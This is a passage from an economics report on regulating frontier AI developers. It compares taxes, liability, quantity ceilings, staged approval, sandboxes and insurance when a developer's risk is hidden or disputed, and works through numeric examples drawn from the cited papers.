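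A developer picks the option on the menu with the greatest private value after payment, regardless of the harm it might cause others. Two developers who value deployment equally will therefore rank the options on any menu in the same order, even if one has a harmless model and the other a very dangerous one. Asking them to report their harm doesn't help, since both would give whichever answer brought better terms. The regulator can find out how much a developer wants to deploy, but can only guess at harm from that.

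It is harder for a regulator to learn how much harm a developer would do to others than to learn a firm's costs. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator gets firms to reveal their costs by letting efficient ones keep some profit. That method doesn't work for harm the developer doesn't bear, however much profit the regulator allows.

The result no longer holds if payments depend on something other than the developer's own choice. They could depend on a test that dangerous models tend to fail, which a later section covers, or on the harm a developer actually causes. If C must pay damages for that harm, its expected payment is 20 and it stays out, even if the regulator knows nothing about C in particular. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) similarly argues that a tax can't reflect everything that affects expected harm, whereas a court needs to assess only the harm that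 happened. But some injurers escape being sued, which weakens their incentives, so Shavell proposes using liability in full and adding a tax to make up for the cases that escape.

Developers may also bear some of the harm themselves, since a disaster would hurt a company's sales and perhaps its employees. But this doesn't help the regulator much unless the developer's loss is closely related to everyone else's.

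### A ceiling when the link is unknown

If the regulator can observe only how much each developer wants to deploy, the best policy depends on how that desire is related to harm. Kang assumes that the regulator knows how strongly developers as a group want to deploy and the average harm per unit of deployment, μ, but not which developers do the harm. The regulator can choose any schedule of payments, but every developer faces the same schedule, and each developer's payment depends only on how much it deploys. The regulator judges each schedule by the lowest total welfare it could produce, given what the regulator knows.

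Kang finds that a quantity ceiling is the best policy in these circumstances for activities that harm others. Every developer deploys as much as it would without regulation, up to a common limit, and pays no tax.

The regulator knows the average harm per unit, μ, but in the worst case all the harm comes from the few developers that deploy the most. Expected harm could then be as high as μ multiplied by the largest quantity anyone deploys. The regulator can lower this figure by reducing that largest quantity, but it should leave smaller deployments alone, because reducing them would give up private value without lowering the figure.

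The best policy can change if the regulator knows whether the developers keenest to deploy tend to do more or less harm per unit. If they tend to do more, the worst case is the same as before and the ceiling is still best. If they tend to do less, the harm can't be concentrated among the largest deployments. The worst case is then that every developer does the same harm per unit, and the best policy is a uniform tax of μ per unit.

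Suppose a developer of type θ gets a net value of θq − q²/2 from deploying q units, so without regulation it chooses q = θ. Types are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the average harm per unit is 0.8. The regulator should lower the ceiling L until the average private value lost across all developers from cutting it one more unit equals 0.8. This gives (10 − L)²/20 = 0.8, so L = 6. The table compares this ceiling with a tax of 0.8 per unit and with no regulation.

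| Policy | Lowest welfare if the link is unknown, or if keener developers do more harm | Lowest welfare if keener developers are known to do less harm |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Tax of 0.8 per unit | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| Ceiling of 6 | 10.8 | 12.2 |

The tax barely helps in the first column, because the largest deployment falls only from 10 to 9.2. In the second column, the ceiling does worse than no regulation, because it stops keen developers whose deployments do little harm. With these numbers, a regulator that wrongly picks the tax loses more than one that wrongly picks the ceiling.

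Kang's result does not support refusing the most dangerous developers. The ceiling of 6 restricts the 40% of developers that want to deploy more than 6 units, including those whose models are harmless, while a dangerous developer that wants to deploy only 5 units can do so.

The point is even clearer when deployment is a yes-or-no decision. Kang finds that for activities that benefit others, without evidence of a favourable link, the best policy is either to require everyone to take part or to do nothing. For harmful activities, the same reasoning implies banning everyone if the average harm exceeds the average gain, and banning no one otherwise. In the original example, A, B and C have an average gain of 9.3 and an average harm of 8.3, so the regulator should let all three deploy, including C. If C's harm were 24 instead of 20, the average harm would be 9.7 and the regulator should ban all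 three, including A and B.

Some of the assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. An official can estimate the average benefit of a vaccine from epidemiological data, but no similar data exist for catastrophes caused by AI, so Faivre and Cen's warning about speculative tax rates applies equally to μ. Another assumption is that harm is proportional to the quantity deployed. That may be reasonable for fraud carried out through a chatbot, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a single misused copy could cause a catastrophe.

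The worst case is also extreme, because a tiny group causes nearly all the harm. A regulator that knows the limits of harm per unit can do better. Kang shows that the best policy for beneficial activities is then a two-rate subsidy. The equivalent for harmful activities is a tax set at the lowest possible harm per unit up to a threshold quantity, and at the highest possible harm per unit beyond it. If harm per unit were always between 0.5 and 2, developers would pay 0.5 for each unit up to the threshold and 2 for each unit above it. If the upper rate is so high that nobody will pay it, the threshold acts as a cap. A regulator that can rule out extremely high harm per unit therefore has a stronger reason to charge for large deployments instead of prohibiting them.

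### Lenders that turn borrowers away

Banks face a similar choice between charging more and refusing to lend. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) asked why banks turn down some applicants who are willing to pay a higher interest rate. In their model, a bank can tell which projects have the same expected return but not which are riskier. A borrower whose project fails can lose no more than the collateral, so the bank bears the rest of the loss.

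Suppose a bank lends 100 with no collateral. A safe project always returns 120, while a risky one returns 150 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, so both return 120 on average. If the bank asks for 120 back, both borrowers are willing to apply. The bank expects 120 from the safe borrower and 96 from the risky one, an average of 108. If it asks for 125, the safe borrower drops out and the bank expects only 100 from the risky one, so the higher charge leaves it worse off.

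If applicants want more loans at 120 than the bank can fund, the bank therefore has a reason to keep the rate there and turn some applicants away. Stiglitz and Weiss call this credit rationing. Among applicants who look identical, some get a loan and others don't, and those who are refused can't get one by offering to pay more.

Instead of refusing the risky borrower, the bank in the example could ask for 135, which would bring its expected return back up to 108. Stiglitz and Weiss show that when the return rises again like this, the market can settle on two interest rates, and some borrowers who are refused at the lower rate get loans at the higher one.

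Risky borrowers are keener to borrow for a reason that also applies to AI developers. The two projects have the same expected return, so the risky borrower gains whatever the bank loses by lending to them. A developer that keeps the profits from a dangerous release and leaves the losses to others is in much the same position. If two releases create the same total value, the one that does more harm to outsiders must bring its developer a larger private gain, so a uniform charge will drive out the safer developer first.

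But this argument depends heavily on the assumption of equal total value. Some dangerous models may be bad products that bring their developers little value. Also, a bank rations credit to protect its own returns, while a safety regulator would be trying to protect people outside the transaction.

Stiglitz and Weiss also say that a higher interest rate can make a borrower choose a riskier project, because interest takes a larger share of a successful safe project's return than of a risky one's. A risk charge that developers pay out of later revenue might have the same effect. A fixed charge that they pay before release doesn't change the relative appeal of safe and risky choices afterwards.

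### Insurers that reject applicants

Insurers often reject people instead of charging them a higher premium. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest US health insurers turned down about one in seven applications for individual cover, according to Hendren's *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2013). This is puzzling because the law generally let insurers charge more for higher risks, and many of the people they reject never suffer the loss. In Hendren's data, only 22.5% of the people whom insurers would refuse long-term care cover entered a nursing home within five years.

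Hendren's explanation is that these applicants know things about their own risk that the insurer can't check. For example, someone who has had a stroke knows whether their children will look after them at home. If an insurer offers cover to everyone who has had a stroke, the people most likely to need a nursing home are the keenest to buy. The insurer has to raise the premium to cover them, which puts off the others.

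The market disappears when nobody will pay the necessary markup over the fair price for even a small amount of cover, because then no policy or menu of policies can break even. The markup must cover the cost of everyone at equal or higher risk, since they would buy the same policy. For a person with a loss probability of p, the premium must be [E/(1 − E)] × [(1 − p)/p] times the fair price, where E is the average loss probability among people at p or above. For example, if loss probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, people must be willing to pay at least double the fair price for any market to exist. Hendren calls the smallest markup that would let the market exist an implicit tax.

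To measure it, Hendren used data from 1993 to 2008 from a long-running US survey of older people. It asked them how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years, to have their work limited by poor health within ten, or to live to a certain age. Later rounds recorded what happened. Hendren used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify who they would reject, then tested whether people's own forecasts predicted the outcome better than the information insurers use to set prices.

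Hendren found signs of private information among the people insurers would reject in all three markets. Among the people insurers would accept, there was no statistically significant sign of it after accounting for the information used in pricing. The estimated implicit taxes are as follows.

| Insurance market | Implicit tax, people insurers would reject | Implicit tax, people insurers would accept |
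|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 82% | 16% |
| Disability | 66% | 7% |
| Life | 42% | 35% |

The evidence is strongest for long-term care insurance. Hendren had over 20,000 observations of people who could be classified, and cites research suggesting that most 65-year-olds would not pay a markup above 60%. Insurers in this market also reject everyone over 80, including healthy people, and Hendren found that healthy people's forecasts start to contain private information at around that age.

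The evidence is less clear in the other two markets. In life insurance, the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. In disability insurance, an earlier estimate put the markup people would pay at 46% to 109%, so a 66% tax might not stop everyone from buying. Hendren thinks the earlier estimate is probably too high, however.

If Hendren is right, high risk alone doesn't make people uninsurable. An insurer that knows an applicant's risk is 30% can set a premium to match. Insurers have trouble when risk varies widely within a group and only the applicants know their own. Similarly, a regulator could set a charge for a class of AI models that it knows are about equally dangerous. This would be much harder for a class where most models are harmless and a few are very dangerous.

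If a government required AI developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would have to set premiums for developers that know more about their own models than any underwriter does. Insurers might refuse a whole category of developers, including safe ones, and the requirement would then exclude those developers even though the government intended it as a charge on risk. Hendren's evidence comes from people insuring themselves against illness, disability and death, so it shows that insurers can refuse a whole category of applicants in a real market, but not how likely this is in AI.

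### The case for richer price schedules

So far, refusing or limiting developers has looked like a reasonable response to poor information. In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that economists are often too quick to reach this conclusion. Economists who argue for limits usually compare them with a tax at a single fixed rate, as in Martin Weitzman's analysis, which a later section covers. But a government can also use a schedule, like an income tax, where the rate depends on the amount being taxed.

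A limit is one such schedule, with a charge of zero up to the limit and an unaffordable charge above it, so the best schedule does at least as well as the best limit. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best schedule sets the charge at each level of the activity equal to the expected harm at that level. The developer then bears its own costs plus the expected harm, so it makes the choice that a fully informed, benevolent planner would make for it, even though the regulator never learns its costs.

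Suppose that deploying at scale e causes expected harm of e². A developer gains either 4 or 8 per unit of scale, with equal probability, and the regulator can't tell which. If the regulator charges e², the developer chooses a scale of 2 when its gain is 4 per unit and a scale of 4 when its gain is 8. Welfare, which is the developer's total gain minus the expected harm, is then 4 or 16, for an average of 10. If the regulator has to set one limit instead, the best it can do is 3, and average welfare is 9 because the limit is too loose in the first case and too tight in the second.

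The schedule also requires less information in one respect, because the regulator can set it knowing only the expected harm at each scale. To find the best limit, the regulator must also know how likely each kind of developer is. According to Kaplow and Shavell, uncertainty about harm doesn't change the argument, because the regulator can charge for the expected amount.

However, the regulator must know that expected amount for every level and observe the level each developer chooses. If the level is the model's true risk, this assumes away the problem of hidden types. With A, B and C, a charge equal to measured risk would give the ideal welfare of 11, but the regulator would have to know that C's risk is 20. If the level is something easier to observe, such as the number of users, two developers with the same number pay the same amount even if one's model is far more dangerous.

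Kaplow and Shavell's simplest result also assumes that harm is unrelated to the cost of reducing it. They think this is usually reasonable for pollution, since a chemical's effect on the body has little to do with the technology for filtering it. The assumption is less convincing for AI, because the same capability can make a model both more profitable to release and more dangerous. If harm and cost are related, Kaplow and Shavell say that the right schedule changes but still works better than a limit. The regulator would set the charge partly by what a developer's choice reveals about that developer. This requires knowing how harm and cost are related, which Kang's regulator doesn't know.

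The two papers are therefore compatible. Kang lets the regulator use any schedule that Kaplow and Shavell would recommend, and finds that a ceiling is best when the regulator knows only the average harm and wants to guard against the worst case. A regulator with good estimates of how harm varies should use a more detailed schedule. A regulator willing to assign probabilities to the possible links between gain and harm, instead of preparing for the worst, might also prefer some kind of charge.

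Kaplow and Shavell add that a regulator can estimate firms' costs of reducing harm by watching how much they cut back at a given tax rate, and then adjust the rate. Firms that obey a fixed limit reveal little about those costs. But the estimates don't show which developers are dangerous, and waiting for accidents would be a poor way to learn about catastrophic risk.

### Are the keenest AI developers the riskiest?

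Nobody seems to have measured whether the AI developers with the most to gain from deployment are also the most dangerous. There are plausible arguments in both directions.

The main reason to expect gain and danger to rise together is that both depend on capability. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to companies that want to fix them and to attackers. A developer that has fallen behind its rivals may also have a lot to gain from releasing a model before it finishes testing. If these effects dominate, a uniform charge would drive out the safer developers first, as it does with A, B and C.

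The developers with the largest revenues can afford the most safety work, and they have the most to lose from a lawsuit or a ban. A developer that releases its model's weights for free may earn little from the release and can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If the model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer has little to gain and poses a high risk, so a uniform charge would work well. But the same charge would also drive out developers of harmless free models.

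How a charge on risk changes which developers deploy may depend on which developers the regulator compares. If safeguards are similar, more capable models are probably both more profitable and more dangerous. But richer companies may have better safeguards on models of similar capability. A charge on all frontier developers would cover companies that differ in both capability and safeguards.

Regulators may eventually be able to compare developers' revenues with the incident reports that SB 53 already requires. But there are only a few frontier developers to compare, and a company that reports more incidents may just be better at noticing them. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to which company is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

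Under Kang's approach, a regulator that doesn't know whether developers that are keener to deploy are more or less dangerous should set a ceiling. It should keep the same ceiling if it finds evidence that they are more dangerous, and switch to a uniform tax only if it has good evidence that they are less dangerous.

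## Disagreement about risk and the case for staged approval

So far, this report has assumed that the developer knows things the regulator doesn't. With a new AI model, neither may know how dangerous it is, and they may sincerely disagree. Even leading researchers disagree about AI's risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could warn about them, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that limits are better than charges when the developer and regulator disagree in this way. They would let the developer test its model by releasing it to a limited number of people. The regulator would then approve a full release or order a withdrawal, depending on the results.

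### Learning from a limited release

Guerreiro and colleagues study one developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer chooses how many people can use its model, and wider use makes it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the model is. In the second, the developer can release the model to everyone or withdraw it. Harm to others is proportional to the number of users. The developer charges users everything the model is worth to them, bears little or none of the harm, and expects less harm than the regulator does.

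A test on n users gives an answer with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, the first few users provide the most information. A small enough test is therefore always worth running if it has some chance of showing that a full release would be worthwhile.

Developer C from the earlier example gains 12 in each period from a full release. Its model is either safe or dangerous, and a full release of a dangerous model does harm of 100 in each period. The regulator thinks the chance of danger is 20% and so expects harm of 20, while C thinks it is 4% and expects harm of 4. Suppose a test on a share m of users reveals which it is with probability √m. A test on a quarter of users then has a 50% chance of settling the question.

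By the regulator's estimate, a full release in the first period would lose 8, so a test on a share m of users loses 8m. The test gives an answer with probability √m, and 80% of the time the answer is that the model is safe and can bring in 12 in the second period. The information is therefore worth 9.6√m. Expected welfare is 9.6√m − 8m, which reaches its maximum of 2.88 when m is 0.36. The regulator would therefore like C to test on 36% of users and then release the model to everyone only if the test shows that it is safe.

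### Damages and taxes when beliefs differ

If C also thought the chance of danger was 20%, damages would produce this result. C would receive all the gains and pay for all the harm, so its expected profit would equal expected welfare whatever it did. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that damages lead to the right amount of testing and the right release decisions whenever the developer and society agree about the risk.

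But C thinks the chance is 4%. It expects to gain 12 and pay 4, so it releases the model to everyone immediately. The regulator expects a loss of 8 in the first period. The full release reveals whether the model is dangerous, and C withdraws it if it is, so the regulator expects a gain of 9.6 in the second period. Expected welfare is 1.6 instead of 2.88.

A tax does better because the regulator can base it on its own estimate. Suppose the regulator charges 20 for a full release in the first period and proportionally less for a smaller one, then revises the rate after the test. A test on a share m now costs C 8m, which is also the regulator's estimate of the cost to society. But C is 96% sure that the model is safe, so it values the information at 11.52√m instead of 9.6√m. It therefore tests on 52% of users, which is more than the regulator wants.

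The regulator could correct this by adding 1.92√m, the amount by which C overvalues the information, to the first-period tax. If C bore some of the harm itself, the tax would also have to correct for its low estimate of that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with both corrections leads to the best outcome.

To charge C extra for its optimism, the regulator has to know what C believes. If it asks, C can avoid the extra tax by claiming to be as worried as the regulator. In the example, this lie would raise C's expected profit from 2.88 to 4.15.

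The regulator could stop asking and charge a single rate per user, which economists call a linear tax. If it charged 21.6 for a full release, C would test on 36% of users. But at that rate, a developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk would test on only 25%. No single rate gets both developers to 36%, so linear taxes generally miss the best outcome when developers' beliefs are private.

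### A test limit followed by approval

The regulator can limit the test to 36% of users instead of taxing it. C will test on as many users as the limit allows, and so will a developer that agrees with the regulator about the risk, since neither pays for the harm. After the test, the regulator approves the model or orders its withdrawal. The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the best outcome, as judged by the regulator's estimate, if developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. When the expected harm is low enough from the start, the regulator skips the test and allows a full release.

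The table compares the policies for developer C. The last column shows what would happen if C were right about the risk.

| Policy | Users in first period | Expected welfare if danger is 20% likely | Expected welfare if danger is 4% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | −16.0 | 16.0 |
| Permanent ban | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Damages | 100% | 1.6 | 19.5 |
| Tax based on the regulator's estimate | 52% | 2.8 | 12.4 |
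| Test limit, then approval | 36% | 2.9 | 9.8 |

The tax does almost as well as the test limit if the regulator is right. The theorem shows that a linear tax generally falls short of the best outcome but doesn't give the size of the gap, which is about 4% in this example.

Limits and charges are also similar in the second period, when the best linear tax is zero if the model is worth releasing and all of the developer's revenue if it isn't. A tax that takes all the revenue is effectively a ban, so approval and taxation differ only in how they control the test.

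Even there, a tax with a sudden jump can have the same effect as the limit. The regulator could charge nothing for a test on exactly 36% of users and, for a test of any other size, charge more than the developer could hope to earn. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's point that a limit is one kind of price schedule. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore make a case against taxes with a single rate, but not against every possible charge.

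If a release can't be reversed, their rule is much simpler. The regulator permits the release if the gain is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise forbids it. They represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which makes any information from a test useless. This seems right for downloadable model weights, because once a few people have them, everyone may soon have them.

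It seems less suitable for a model that the company runs on its own computers. The first users may come to depend on the model so much that nobody can take it away, but the company can still refuse to serve anyone else. If that were true of C's model, the best test would cover about 6% of users and expected welfare would be 1.25, compared with zero if the regulator forbade the release. A test that the developer can't undo can still be worthwhile, but it should be much smaller.

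### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model under the project, intending to gather information about possible risks before a wider release.

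In the paper's analysis, a developer that bore none of the harm would never run such a test voluntarily, because every extra user would add to its profit. A voluntary test suggests that the developer expects to bear some of the harm, perhaps through damage to its reputation, or that it cares about the people affected. A developer might also limit access for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

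The Mythos release shows that staged release is practical for at least one frontier developer, but not that Anthropic chose the right number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues would expect an unregulated developer to test on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm the test might do. The case also fits poorly with their assumption that developers are more optimistic than society. A developer that is more worried than society may stay below the regulator's limit, in which case the limit has no effect.

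### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's estimate of the risk, and their results depend heavily on this choice. If C is right that the chance of danger is only 4%, damages are worth 19.5 and staged approval is worth 9.8. In that case, staged approval holds back a model that is probably safe, and keeps it off the market in the second period if the test is inconclusive.

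In the example, staged approval beats damages only if the true chance of danger is above about 18%. An outsider who gave the two estimates equal weight would put the chance at 12% and prefer damages. If the first users keep the model permanently, a smaller test is suitable and the threshold falls to about 11%, so the outsider would prefer staged approval. At least with these numbers, the difficulty of undoing a release is a stronger argument for staged approval than disagreement is.

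To choose the size of the test, the regulator must also estimate the expected harm and how much a test of each size would reveal. If it greatly overestimates the harm, it will run tests that are too small and then refuse models it should approve, and if it underestimates the harm, it will skip the test. A tax based on the same bad estimate would go wrong too, so poor information about harm doesn't by itself favour either policy.

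Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the test results and learns the same thing from them. They use the test to produce information that neither side has, not to find out which developers are hiding something. A developer that already knew its model's weak points might choose test users who were unlikely to find them. Tests meant to drive such developers away need a different design.

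A test on real users is also a poor way to detect rare catastrophes. If a dangerous model causes a disaster once in a thousand deployments of a given size, a single test of that size will almost always go well. The developer may then become more confident despite having learned little.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) deals with this sort of misplaced confidence. In its model, a regulator and a developer begin with the same beliefs. As the technology advances, the developer learns at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what the developer will learn or how. The developer is also more willing to gamble, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm. Development and deployment can be stopped but not undone. The regulator wants the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns and however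 willing it is to gamble.

The proposed solution is an "adaptive sandbox", in which the developer pays nothing up to a limit and may not go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own information. The limit moves as that information improves or worsens.

The developer's private information can improve on what the regulator would have achieved alone, but can't make it worse. If the developer goes all the way to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator had been in charge. If the developer stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging, and the regulator, being more cautious, would have wanted to stop too with the same information.

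A linear tax doesn't offer the same guarantee. Suppose the next stage of a deployment brings a gain of 12 and causes harm of 100 if the model is dangerous. The developer bears half of any harm. The developer and the regulator both put the chance of danger at 20%, so the developer expects a profit of 2 and the regulator expects society to lose 8. A tax slightly above 2 stops the developer, as the regulator wants.

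Suppose some internal tests go well and the developer's estimate of the chance of danger falls to 18%. It expects a profit of 3 before tax, so it pays the tax and goes ahead. If the regulator had seen the same tests, it would still have expected a loss of 6, and would want to continue only if the chance fell below 12%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, where the developer has become confident enough to continue but not confident enough for the regulator to agree.

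They show that weak optimism is the worst case for a broad class of policies without a hard limit. In this case, the developer at each stage either discovers that the technology is harmful or, seeing no bad news, becomes just confident enough to continue. People plausibly learn about rare and sudden disasters this way. If possible losses keep growing relative to possible gains as the technology advances, a policy with no hard limit can turn out arbitrarily badly.

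Fairly small differences in caution can matter. In one example, Koh and Sanguanmoo measure caution with a standard coefficient of risk aversion, where a higher number means more caution. They set the regulator's coefficient at 2. If the developer's is 1.6, the worst-case loss levels off as the technology advances, but if it is 1.4, the loss grows without bound.

A hard limit stops even a developer that has good private evidence that its model is safe, because the regulator can't tell it from one that is only weakly optimistic. The argument for the limit, like the argument for Kang's ceiling, depends on wanting to guard against the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that this is often a poor guide to policy, but think it suits technologies that could cause disasters. In one special case where the regulator knows how the developer learns, the best policy is a tax whose rate varies with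 the level of the technology, but the right rates are very sensitive to the details of the learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also object to relying on liability. A court can charge for harm only after the truth about the technology is known, and for some technologies this would mean letting developers go far enough to cause the harm the policy is supposed to prevent.

### Sandboxes in practice

Regulators already use similar policies. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on a growing number of people in successive phases, and either the company or the regulator can stop the trial. Britain's financial regulator proposed sandboxes for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 jurisdictions had some version by 2020. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, as a later section describes.

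The theory suggests how some of these schemes could go wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator shouldn't reward a developer for advancing within the limit, because the reward makes the developer less willing to stop after bad news. They cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who argues that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the companies in their sandboxes and so helped spread harmful products such as predatory loans.

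The regulator must also be willing to keep to the limit, even if, for example, a developer stalls in the hope of getting better terms. Under the adaptive sandbox, a developer gains nothing by stalling, because stopping early only convinces the regulator that stopping was right. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee gives the regulator so little reason to change its mind.

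### Limits on speed

Some risks become clearer just because time passes. Side effects may take years to appear, and outside researchers may discover a problem while a developer does nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add this kind of learning to their earlier analysis. With this addition, the regulator gets the best guarantee by limiting how far the technology may advance by each date and basing later limits on what it has learned by then.

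Going slowly leaves the regulator and the developer free to stop later if they get bad news. In the version of C's example where the first users keep the model permanently, the best test covers about 6% of users. If there is a 30% chance that outside researchers will settle the question before the second period, the best test covers about 3%, because the regulator has less need to learn from users and more reason to wait.

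A slower pace also gives people time to make the technology safer or to pass laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this by assuming that a dangerous technology may become safe over time, but is less likely to once it operates on a large scale. Under these assumptions, a speed limit is still the best policy, although the regulator has to recalculate it.

They don't claim that AI needs a speed limit now. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

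Their theory also assumes the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced. This is a serious weakness when the theory is applied to AI, as the problems with a limit on pre-training loss showed.

### When charges do as well or better

Staged adoption doesn't always require limits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), companies in many sectors decide when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. Some cannot switch back afterwards. Each year without a disaster makes everyone more confident, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

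Acemoglu and Lensman find that a separate tax for each sector leads to the best outcome. The tax equals the expected damage that the sector would do to others:

μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage to society is δ and the part the company suffers is γ, both measured relative to the technology's quality Q. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over all future years.

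In the main numerical example, μ is 20%, λ is 5%, η is one half and ρ is 4%. For a sector that would do damage to others worth twice its output, the formula gives an initial tax of about 71% of output if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year. If it grows at 3.8%, the tax is five times output, which no company would pay, so the tax excludes the sector as effectively as a ban. As years pass without a disaster, the tax falls relative to output and more sectors switch to the new technology. This takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one, because a faster-growing technology would also do more damage.

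A uniform tax achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also suffer the most. Otherwise, companies switch in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning the most damaging sectors from switching can then be better than no regulation. They consider this a second-best policy for a government that can't tax each sector separately, and find that combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

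The separate taxes work because the regulator knows how much damage each sector would do, companies agree with the regulator about the chance of a disaster, and using the technology reveals nothing about its safety. C's tax was slightly wrong because C was too hopeful about what the test would show, and that problem disappears when there is nothing to learn from a test. Disagreement would still matter for a company that expected to bear some of the damage, since the regulator would have to raise the tax to offset the company's low estimate of its own losses.

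*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) favours charges even though it allows for people learning by using a technology. In it, researchers can improve either of two competing technologies, both of which might be harmful. Suppose the current version of the first technology is worth 10 to its users but does harm of 15 to others, while an improved version would be worth 20 and do the same harm. If the technology were banned, nobody would have a reason to improve it. A tax of 15 would stop people using the current version, but the improved version would still be profitable, so researchers would keep working on it.

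Gans finds that taxing a technology known to be harmful is always at least as good as banning its use. Banning research is worse still, because companies may keep using the existing harmful version. A regulator could also promise to lift a ban on use once the technology improved, much as the approval rule lets a model through after a good test, but researchers would have to believe the promise.

This advantage over a ban depends on the harm being fairly small. Gans assumes that the harm is no greater than the value of the improved technology. If the harm were 50 instead of 15, the improved version would still not be worth using, and the tax and the ban would have the same effect. The possibility of making a model more useful is therefore a weak argument for a charge if the model might cause a catastrophe, unless the developer can also make it safer.

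Gans also finds that liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance. If a government can tax only technologies it already knows to be harmful, the tax drives companies towards an untested rival that might be just as bad. Liability covers both technologies, because a company that adopts the untested one has to consider the damages it might owe. This works only if the company estimates those damages correctly. Gans assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about harm, whereas C would expect to pay only a fifth of what the regulator expects it to pay.

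## Harm greater than a developer can pay for

Developer C expected to pay too little in damages because it underestimated the danger of its model. A developer that estimates the danger correctly will still expect to pay too little if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Lawyers call such a person or company judgment-proof. Charges, insurance and wider liability can all reduce this shortfall, but each requires someone to know, before any harm occurs, facts about the model that a court would otherwise learn only afterwards.

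### What the developer expects to pay

Suppose a release causes harm H with probability p, and the developer has assets A. A court can't collect more than A, so the developer's expected payment is

p × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. The expected harm is p × H. The two are equal if the developer owns at least H, but any harm beyond A costs the developer nothing.

Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets would make a $1 billion profit by releasing a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the release would do more harm than good. But the developer can pay at most $200 billion, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of that, or $0.2 billion, and it releases the model.

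Suppose a safeguard costing $0.3 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.02%. The expected harm would fall to $0.4 billion, and the release would be worth $0.3 billion after all costs, so the best outcome is to release the model with the safeguard. However, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payment by only $0.16 billion, so the developer doesn't install it. The developer would install it only if it had more than $375 billion to lose.

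Shavell (1986) described both mistakes in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, and then spend too little on its safety. Shavell found that the second mistake is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. This is because proper care removes liability completely under a negligence rule, but only makes it less likely under strict liability. If courts treated the safeguard in the example as proper care, the developer would install it once it had more than $300 billion at stake. With $200 billion, it would not install the safeguard under either rule.

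The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a catastrophe. Reducing the harm from $2 trillion to $300 billion would save it nothing, because it would lose all of its $200 billion either way. This is a serious problem for AI because measures such as restricting access or preparing to shut a model down quickly work partly by containing the harm.

### Charging or insuring before the harm

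A regulator could charge the developer in advance, at $2 billion for a release without the safeguard and $0.4 billion for a release with it. The developer could easily pay either charge, even though it couldn't pay $2 trillion after a catastrophe. It would install the safeguard, release the model and keep $0.3 billion. If the developer also remained liable for damages, the charge would need to cover only the part that a court couldn't collect, p × (H − A), which is $1.8 billion without the safeguard and $0.36 billion with it.

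To set these charges, the regulator must know the size of the harm and its probability with and without the safeguard, and must be able to check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't check, it has to charge the same amount either way. A charge of $2 billion keeps the developer out, and a charge of $0.4 billion lets it release the model without the safeguard.

With compulsory insurance, an insurer has to make these estimates. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. The cover has to be compulsory because part of the premium pays for losses that the person would otherwise escape. In Shavell's earlier model, parties that care only about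 their average return never voluntarily buy liability insurance if their assets are less than the harm.

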